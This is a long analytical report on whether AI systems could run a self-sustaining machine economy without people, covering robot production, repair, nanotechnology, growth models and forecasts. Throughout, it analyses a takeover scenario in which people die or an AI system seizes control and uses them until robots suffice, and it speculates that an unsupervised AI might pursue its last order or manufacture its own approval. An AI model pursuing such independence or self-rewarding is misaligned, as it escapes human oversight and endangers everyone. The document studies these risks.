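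Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research company, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, another research company, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Perhaps these groups counted different kinds of machines.

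The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, with more than 16,000 of those in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, a little over three times Epoch's estimate for 2025. Doubling every six months would have given 64,000. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that in the first half of the year, over 60% of the robots went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses.

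A sudden plague would leave AI systems with about 54,000 humanoid robots, based on adding Epoch's figure for 2025 to Counterpoint's for 2026. Many of these were built to perform or greet customers. Factories also contain five million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), but most are arms fixed in one place, so they can't walk to a broken pump.

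### Gears, factories and the people who run them

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them was almost unlimited. They looked first at past emergencies, such as the Second World War, when American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, up from 1.25-fold a year before the war. In the cases most like robotics, a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Money didn't remove every delay, and the United States still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

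Making new robots requires new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

Precision gears limit humanoid robot production more than any other part. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a set of gears, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. A simple humanoid uses about six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if no other industry uses any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Torque sensors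 and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motors with their gears) per hand, and if much of the industry copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, because they require precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

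They estimate how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. The market researcher IDC doesn't assume such a surge and forecasts just over 750,000 shipments by 2030, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

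The Epoch study assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them, not counting suppliers' workers. If one robot could replace one worker, an AI system without people would need up to 160,000 capable robots for these jobs alone. That is about three times the number of humanoids that companies shipped between January 2025 and September 2026.

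Denain and Rivière also mostly leave out robots that build robots, though they expect these to speed up production after the first few waves. Their range may therefore be too low for a world where people and capable robots work together. The range is of little use for a world without people, because nobody would be there to build the first wave.

### Touch or control

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoids lack a sense of touch and that current training methods won't give them one. Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and one of his companies sold thousands of humanoids to factories. His present company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

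A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she gets, and takes four times as long.

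Figure and Tesla, two American companies that make humanoids, plan to train the robots on video of people using their hands. They hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which were all trained on huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that before those successes, engineers had spent decades learning to record sound, pictures and text so that a person somewhere else could understand them. No one has learned to record and replay touch that way, so the videos leave out much of the information needed to control a hand. He adds that nobody has built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

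Binder sees control as the main limit. People have long done skilled work with crude hardware. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder says these hooks have no sense of touch, though the wearer does feel the pull of the cable. He also expects new factories to need less dexterity, because a tool can be built into the robot's arm instead of gripped.

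The match experiment also gives Binder some support, because the woman eventually lit the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips made her about 20 seconds slower. But she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with matches.

Cotra also suspects that control is the larger problem. She wants to know why good robot hands don't exist, and asks whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million, a question she and Lee leave open. If someone could, the problem is cost, and mass production might solve it. If nobody could build one at any price, Brooks's objection is much stronger.

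### What robots could do in 2026

The best recent evidence that the way robots were controlled was holding them back comes from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study in which general AI models operated an ordinary robot arm with a two-finger gripper and three cameras. The models had no training for the tasks and no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. With Claude Opus 5.5 in control, the arm succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks, such as nesting cups or putting every tool except the hammer in a bin. Two leading models built specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison favours Opus somewhat, because it could recover when a collision stopped the arm, whereas a collision ended the other models' trials.

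In simulation, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 on the same equipment raised the success rate from 35% to 83%. The models also worked around the gripper's limits. When a book lay too flat to pick up, one model pushed it to the edge of the table and gripped the part that stuck out. But as control improves, the robot's hardware accounts for more of the remaining failures. In 101 of the 206 simulated trials that Opus 5.5 failed, the gripper could not handle the object's shape or weight.

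General models also handle changes in a scene better than models trained specifically for robots. The 2026 paper *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* tested three general models on 50 simulated tasks after a single demonstration and some rehearsal. They kept at least 95% of their success rate when the scenes changed, while the robot-specific models kept at most 65%.

They are very slow, though. Successful trials in Apple's experiment took an average of 280 seconds, 211 of which the arm spent waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues say the method is not yet practical. In *MESA* (2026), another test in simulation, a model's reasoning took about 13 times as long as the robot's movements.

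Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has tested a faster kind of model for controlling robots. The model folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first used those arms by remote control, according to The Decoder. Small changes in instructions can also greatly affect performance. In an early test with an air fryer, the company's robot succeeded 5% of the time. After researchers spent half an hour improving how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time, BusinessGhana reported.

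Success rates fall outside the laboratory. In September, Figure sent humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model without the company's large dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot left any part of the job undone or a person had to step in for safety. The homes, towels and toys were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on the three chores elsewhere, according to Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet.

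In November, the Chinese company AgiBot had six robots run a working shop in Shanghai for 24 hours (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026). They handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one couldn't stock shelves, and one left the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around (Neely, *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, 2026). With no people around, another robot would have to solve problems like the full bin.

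None of this is repair work, which involves a lot of screws and plugs. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, includes tasks such as turning a screw and plugging in a charger. The four robot models it tested completed some steps of these tasks but often had almost no success at finishing them. Models like the one Apple used might do better, but *X2Real* didn't test any.

### A robot that lasts a week

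Lee worries less about whether a robot can do a job once than about how long it can keep doing it. He notes that a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years, and a cut finger heals. He imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. He says no business could afford to use a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

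Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. His calculation leaves out repairs, and Lee's robot would break down about six times in that period.

Real robots do wear out in places like the elbow. According to the investment-research site Sacra, Figure redesigned the electronics in its humanoids' forearms and wrists to make them more robust after earlier models worked in a BMW car factory. Short demonstrations can't show how reliable the newest robots are. Neely reports that two humanoids made by the Chinese company Xiaomi sorted parts through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions. Even if each robot broke down every 168 hours on average, both would finish such a shift without a breakdown about 91% of the time (e^(−16/168)).

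### When a fleet can repair itself

Without people, robots would have to repair other robots. Suppose a robot works for T hours on average before it fails, and each repair takes r hours of robot work, including the work of making and delivering the parts. The share of the fleet's labour that goes into repairs is then

share = r / T

Lee's robot lasts a week, or 168 hours. If each repair takes 20 robot-hours, repairs use about 12% of the fleet's labour (20 ÷ 168), leaving 88% for other work. If each takes 168 robot-hours, repairs use all of the fleet's labour. If each takes 200, repairs need 119% of the labour the fleet has, so broken robots pile up until none are working.

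| Robot-hours per repair | Failure every 168 hours | Failure every 1,000 hours | Failure every 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 48% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 119% | 20% | 2% |

These figures are illustrative, since the 168 hours comes from Lee's example and the repair times are guesses. But the formula shows that longer-lasting robots can compensate for slow repairs. In Apple's trials, the robot took about four times as long as its movements required. If repairs were equally slow, a 20-hour job would take about 80 hours, and repairs would use nearly half the fleet's labour, although a robot probably wears out more slowly while standing still.

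Failed repairs increase the labour needed. If only 56% of repair attempts succeeded, which is Figure's rate for household chores, and each failed attempt took the full 20 hours, the fleet would spend about 21% of its labour on repairs. Below a success rate of about 12%, it couldn't keep itself running. The near-zero scores for screws and plugs are well below that.

Some robots will be beyond repair. If building a new one takes B robot-hours and each lasts L working hours before it has to be scrapped, the fleet can maintain itself only if

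r/T + B/L < 1

If each robot took 2,000 hours of labour to build and lasted 20,000 hours, replacing worn-out robots would use another 10% of the available labour. The remaining labour would have to maintain the power supply, mines and chip factories before the system could grow.

Lee thought a system that needed only a thousand workers could tolerate weekly breakdowns. That is manageable if each repair takes 20 hours of work, but not if it takes 200. Much of the difference would come from the work of making parts. A robot could swap an elbow motor in an hour if it had a spare, but without suppliers, a share of the work of mining the copper, cutting the gears and running the motor factory would also have to fit within the 20 hours.

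### Machines the size of molecules

An AI system might avoid some of these problems by inventing machines that grow their own parts, as living things do. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to small, self-copying, partly biological machines. She thinks this could come before self-sufficiency based on ordinary robots.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed an "assembler", a machine about the size of a large molecule that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where its instructions specified. His main evidence was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by following genetic instructions. A sufficiently general assembler could build another. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, there would be about 68 billion after ten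 hours, provided the chemicals didn't run out.

Living cells are self-copying machines, so such machines can be very small. Some pond bacteria make nearly all their own parts from water, air, sunlight and dissolved minerals, which brings them much closer to full closure than NASA's proposed 100-tonne lunar factory. But bacteria don't make processors or repair transformers. Drexler proposed machines made of much stiffer materials, such as diamond, that could build almost any stable structure. Living cells are much weaker evidence that those machines are possible.

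Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, raised two objections to assemblers in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to guide several atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there wouldn't be room for enough "fingers" to do this because the fingers would also be made of atoms. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving and be unable to release them.

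Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build complex molecules without them. In a debate that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines would share these limits if they worked like enzymes, and asked what chemistry they would use if they worked without water. Drexler said that machinery would bring the molecules together in a controlled way, without any liquid. Smalley did not accept that pressing molecules together would reliably make them react as intended.

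The sticky fingers problem is not an absolute barrier. Also in 2003, researchers in Japan used the very fine tip of an atomic force microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. But moving one atom on a prepared surface is far simpler than building a machine that can copy itself. The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments.

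### Calculation against experiment

Yudkowsky gives nanotech machines a large role in his account of AI risk. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin explains why they would suit an AI system that wanted independence from people. They could run without human help, multiply within days once the first ones worked, and perhaps compute better than chips, so the system wouldn't need a robot industry as large as the world economy. Turchin expects much less from engineered organisms because he doesn't think an AI system could move its computations into living tissue. He notes that many people consider both superintelligence and this kind of nanotechnology unlikely, so he wrote a scenario that needs neither.

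How long the invention would take depends on how much a very intelligent system could work out without experiments. Yudkowsky thinks it could work out a great deal. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Chemists have known the basic equations that govern molecules since the 1920s, but the computing needed to solve them exactly grows extremely fast with the number of electrons, so they use approximations. Small errors matter because the speed of a reaction is roughly proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier the molecules must cross, T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature, an error in E of 5.7 kilojoules per mole, less than 2% of the energy of an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms, makes the predicted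 speed wrong by a factor of ten. A self-copying machine would depend on a very large number of reactions, and unwanted ones would have to stay rare throughout.

Biologists have run into the limits of designing from theory, even with much simpler goals. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that could grow by itself in a laboratory. The team's first design, based largely on what biologists already knew, had failed to produce a living cell. In the version that worked, the team didn't know what 149 of the genes did. The bacterium grew in a rich broth that supplied many of its building blocks, much as von Neumann's hypothetical machine picked ready-made parts out of a sea.

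AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives more support to Yudkowsky's view because in many cases it replaced months of laboratory work with a calculation. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century, and no such collection exists for Drexler's machines because nobody has built any.

Suppose one round of making, testing and redesigning a molecule takes two weeks. If a project needs 100 rounds, each building on the last, it will take almost four years. A system clever enough to need only ten would finish in about five months. Testing thousands of designs in parallel in each round might reduce the number of rounds, but it wouldn't make the molecules react or the cells grow any faster. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some alternative to ordinary robots, but thinks finding one could plausibly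 take decades.

Somebody would also have to run the laboratory. While people are alive, an AI system could hire or direct them, as Cotra imagines. If they died before finishing the work, robots would have to handle the samples, clean the equipment and repair it when it broke.

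## How soon and how fast a machine economy could grow

Today, a company that keeps building factories eventually runs out of people to staff them. A machine economy would not have that limit, because machines would do all the work, including building more machines. Its growth would depend on how quickly the machines could copy the whole industrial system. Economists can estimate this speed from records of what existing industries buy. The start date is much harder to estimate, and forecasts differ by decades.

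### A maximum growth rate from two industries

The method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then compile the answers into a table of what each industry needs from every other. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

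Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines and makes only steel and more machines. Fifty machines make 14 tonnes of steel each a year, or 700 tonnes. The other 50 build 1.4 new machines each a year, or 70 machines. Each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel, so building 70 uses all 700 tonnes. If ten machines wear out each year, the economy gains 60 machines a year for every 100 it has. At that rate it doubles in about 14 months (0.693 ÷ 0.6 = 1.16 years).

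The economy grows this fast only with the right mix of industries. If 90 machines made steel and ten built machines, the economy would gain 14 machines a year and lose ten to wear, so it would grow by 4% and most of the steel would go unused. Consumption also slows growth. If people took half of the 70 new machines for their own purposes, growth would fall from 60% to 25%.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

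x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as steel, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so growing at rate g takes gBx. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which these three uses take up all the output. For the machines in the example, 70 = 0 + 10 + g × 100, so g is 0.6.

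### Binder's results for the American economy

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. Binder assumes that robots and computers can replace every worker but that no other technology improves. He starts with free labour and then adds the things that would slow growth, one at a time. His growth rates give these doubling times, in years:

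| What the calculation includes | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| + the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| + more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| + consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The costs of robots and computing have little effect on the doubling time because Binder expects both to be cheap compared with the workers they replace. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of more than 100 workers. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present hours would be 2.1 years instead of 1.2.

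Consumption makes the largest difference, and a machine economy without people wouldn't have any, so on these figures it would double in about 1.2 to 1.5 years. An AI system expanding industry for its own ends wouldn't need customers. One reader of Binder's series doubted that an economy could keep doubling, since somebody would have to want a new car every other day, but that doubt is reasonable only for an economy that serves people.

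### Ores, energy and building time

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne. This would lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 a year to about 0.77, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

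Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At the costs projected for 2030, an all-electric economy would double in about 1.5 years with solar power and 1.4 years with nuclear, before allowing for construction delays. At today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder accepts is not enough, and adding more would slow growth further. An AI system with no people to protect might keep burning coal, although a hotter planet would make its data centres harder to cool.

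Power supply limits growth because building power stations takes energy. If a power system needs T years to produce the energy that went into it, the economy can't grow faster than 1/T a year. Binder puts this payback time at about 1.6 years for an all-electric economy running on present-day solar farms, counting everything that goes into the farms. This limits growth to 0.64 a year.

Most of a solar panel's material helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder sketches a much thinner panel that lasts one year, because newer panels would soon outnumber it in a fast-growing economy. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Counting the factories that make it as well, the power system could double in ten days to a month. This sketch allows for decades of engineering progress and relies on solar materials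 that nobody yet produces at scale. It also covers only power, and Binder thinks robots and chips could take longer to multiply because their supply chains are longer.

Unfinished factories produce nothing, and a fast-growing economy loses a lot of potential growth while it waits for them. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials tied up for two years could have more than doubled. If the materials in new buildings were tied up for two years on average, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder expects robot crews to finish a factory in three to six months, and the average wait would be about half that because builders add the materials gradually. A three-month wait would lower the rate only to 0.73.

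### Old steel mills and the wrong mix of industries

Binder then let production methods change, using only technology that exists or has existed. Without human workers, factories wouldn't need offices or vehicles with cabs. AI could run the average plant more like the best ones. Companies could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner and return to methods that used more labour and fewer machines. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers per tonne than a modern one but needed less equipment, which would be an advantage once robots were cheap. Binder's central estimate with these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months.

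Some of these improvements are better supported than others. It is fairly clear that a factory without people needs no offices. But Binder acknowledges that the limits on how cheaply companies could build each type of equipment are Claude's engineering estimates and are not based on measurements.

These rates assume that an economy already has the right mix of industries, which the American economy does not. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, but the fastest-growing mix would need about 17%. Binder therefore modelled the transition between the two mixes, using the output of electricity and other utilities as a rough measure of the economy's size. If half of all output is reinvested and construction delays last half a year, utility output in the model doubles 4.3 years after full automation and doubles again 2.3 years later. The number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions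 within a few years.

The transition model assumes a planner who always makes the best investment. Real companies and governments would not do this, though an AI system that controlled the whole economy might come closer. The model also starts with the entire American economy intact and producing. Binder expects that factories might employ more people during the early boom than before it.

A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought the calculations showed that rapid industrial growth was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since Binder asks what would follow if machines could do every job, and his tables can't show whether they will.

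### People first, then robots, then microscopic machines

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar initial speed using a different method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide the growth of a machine economy into three stages.

The first is AI-directed labour, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive and companies about three times as well organised. The number of manual workers would also double as AI took over office jobs.

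Each of these figures is uncertain, and the tenfold total is probably too high. The threefold gain assumes that AI can bring the average company up to the level of the best. Binder counted only about a third of similar gaps between factories as removable by AI, since the rest reflected things like location, prices and measurement errors. Output also couldn't rise tenfold until the better-directed workers had enough furnaces, ore and electricity.

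In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making more robots. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to shorten this to about a year or less. They also compare the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work, which gives a doubling time of five months. They lengthen this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make engineering and management cheaper. Their method and Binder's both compare what industry produces with the equipment it needs, so the agreement between the two results is weaker support than agreement between independent measurements would be.

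They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. They estimate that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings each time, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots as at the start.

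The third stage consists of microscopic machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this upper limit partly on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains, so fast copying doesn't rule out complex behaviour. But flies and rats don't come close to full closure, because they eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't build anything like a power station.

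### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most developed argument for slower growth. They are economists at Stanford University who treat production as a chain of tasks, where a large amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. They combine the tasks with the formula

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of one task, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for each other. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, total output would rise by less than a fifth even if machines became infinitely productive at all the office and other mental work that now earns a third of national income.

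They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in their model reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. It becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

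Critics think the model misses what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model assumes new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas companies would direct research at the tasks holding production back. The model also has no separate supply of digital workers that could grow with investment. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects earlier automation, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years, much more slowly than Binder's machine economy.

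Binder's calculation begins after machines have replaced every worker, while Jones and Tonetti are mostly concerned with how long that takes. Their model also produces explosive growth once the last weak link is gone. They disagree mainly about how fast an economy can grow while a few tasks still need people.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people had to do the other 5%, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Binder gets 20-fold growth because he moves the freed workers into the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of those tasks fixed. If everyone could move and learn the new work, the remaining tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and even the weak-links formula would allow at least 20-fold growth.

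Neither figure applies if the people are dead, because when σ is below 1, a single task with no output reduces total output to zero. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could not happen either, because people do all of its physical work.

### Whether chips would hold everything back

One reader of Binder's series suspected that chip production would be the main limit on growth, perhaps after several doublings, because even unlimited money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a machine economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that the economy could make up for slow production by building more chip factories. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that the problem might be hidden in his tables because they group chips into a larger industry. He also asked whether the difficulty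 applied only to the most advanced chips, since older designs might be much easier to make in quantity.

Binder's reply works if chips are expensive, because an economy can afford a high price for something that makes up a small share of its costs, but not if the economy can't make chips at all. Input-output tables record how much a chip factory spends on wages, but not what its workers know, so they can't show whether a robot could do the job. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, though it bought its most advanced AI processors from Taiwan and the machines to make such chips from the Netherlands. A machine economy alone on the planet would have no one to buy these from.

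### Starting small or starting incomplete

Suppose that everyone dies when robots already run a complete industrial system one-thousandth the size of the American economy. If the system doubles in size every 1.2 years, it will match that economy in about 12 years. A system one-millionth the size would take about 24. An AI system planning to operate for centuries could accept either delay. Growth might be faster in the early years if abandoned factories and their power supply were still usable, because robots could work in them instead of building new ones.

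A system that lacks one essential process is in a much worse position. Even if it were half the size of the American economy, it could shrink every year as the parts it couldn't make wore out. The outcome of a plague therefore depends mainly on whether machines can already do every essential task when it strikes.

An AI system that takes control while people are alive could have them do the tasks its robots can't yet do. Binder's account of the transition suggests that robots would need at least several years to take over these tasks, even after becoming capable of nearly everything, and people could strike throughout that time. Jones makes the related point that an attack that damages one link in such a chain of tasks can do great harm.

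### Forecasts of when

Forecasts about AI in the late 2020s and the 2030s often concern quite different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that does AI research better than the best people | Probably 2027 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee, in his discussion with Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10 to 20% never |

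*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group moved the forecast earlier because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group published the update quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, has also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

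These forecasts cover what AI can do on a computer, so they could come true while people still built every power station and repaired every robot. They matter to self-sufficiency because better AI might design robots, control them and run factories. Suppose AI could operate robots as well as people by the end of 2028, and investors began Binder's transition immediately. Utility output would double by early 2033 and again by the middle of 2035, a few months before Cotra's ten years are up. Her forecast therefore doesn't require faster growth than Binder's, but it leaves little time for delay. Two doublings also would not necessarily mean that machines could do everything.

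In her forecast, Cotra assumes that companies will automate physical and mental work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also allows for a route through microscopic machines, which Lee thinks could take decades to invent.

They disagree less about manufacturing speed. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Going from the roughly 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 to 100 million takes about 11 doublings, or one every 11 to 22 months over Lee's range. That is close to the pace Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect. Lee also accepts that production growth becomes fairly predictable once a suitable robot exists. Most of the 40 years between his median and Cotra's ten-year mark must therefore come from the wait for that robot and from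 the last few tasks he expects companies to leave to people.

This year's rapid rise in humanoid robot shipments counts against Lee's forecast by his own test, but only a small share of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to factories. The evidence will be much stronger if factories start buying them in large numbers and keep them working for years.

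## What an AI would do with the world once nobody instructs it

A machine economy would keep doubling only if something in it kept deciding to expand it. Today's AI systems mostly act only on request. If everyone died, they might finish their current jobs and then do nothing until the power failed.

An AI system trained to follow instructions could do several things if the instructions stopped. It could wait, or try to work out what its operators would have wanted. It could also carry on with its last order, which would matter far more if the order was to build as many power stations as possible than if it was to translate a letter. If training had left it seeking the approval it used to get for good answers, it might look for a way to produce that approval itself.

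### Models with no task

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing tables. The prompts were as open as "Do what you want." In 80% of 1,800 runs, the model wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of time or turns. It usually read the records, often several times. In about a third of runs, it stated that it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a short summary instead, 86% of runs produced something.

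Most of these models were small or old, and they had no way to ask a user a question, so a model that would have asked one looked the same as one that did nothing. A later round included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a prompt to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one outstanding decision in 87% of runs, compared with 3% for nine of the original models. Some of the idleness may therefore come from a lack of ability that newer models would not share.

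Stronger models also found things to do in an earlier experiment. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each. In each run, the program restarted the model ten times and passed on its notes. The model could only store memories and message a human operator. In seven runs the model set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, spent one run inventing a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents. In four runs the model experimented on itself, for example by trying to predict its own next action. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the model philosophised about its own nature.

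No model asked for more capabilities or tried to outlast its session. That is mildly reassuring, but ten cycles is a short run, and the models had no tools for acquiring anything. They were also given a kind of instruction, since the prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

### Models talking to themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 and telling them they were free to do as they liked. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most pairs were discussing cosmic unity, thanking each other profusely and exchanging Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" state and said it had not trained for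 it. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching that state.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, too small to notice in an ordinary answer. When Claude talks only to itself, each reply strengthens the bias a little, and no outside input corrects it.

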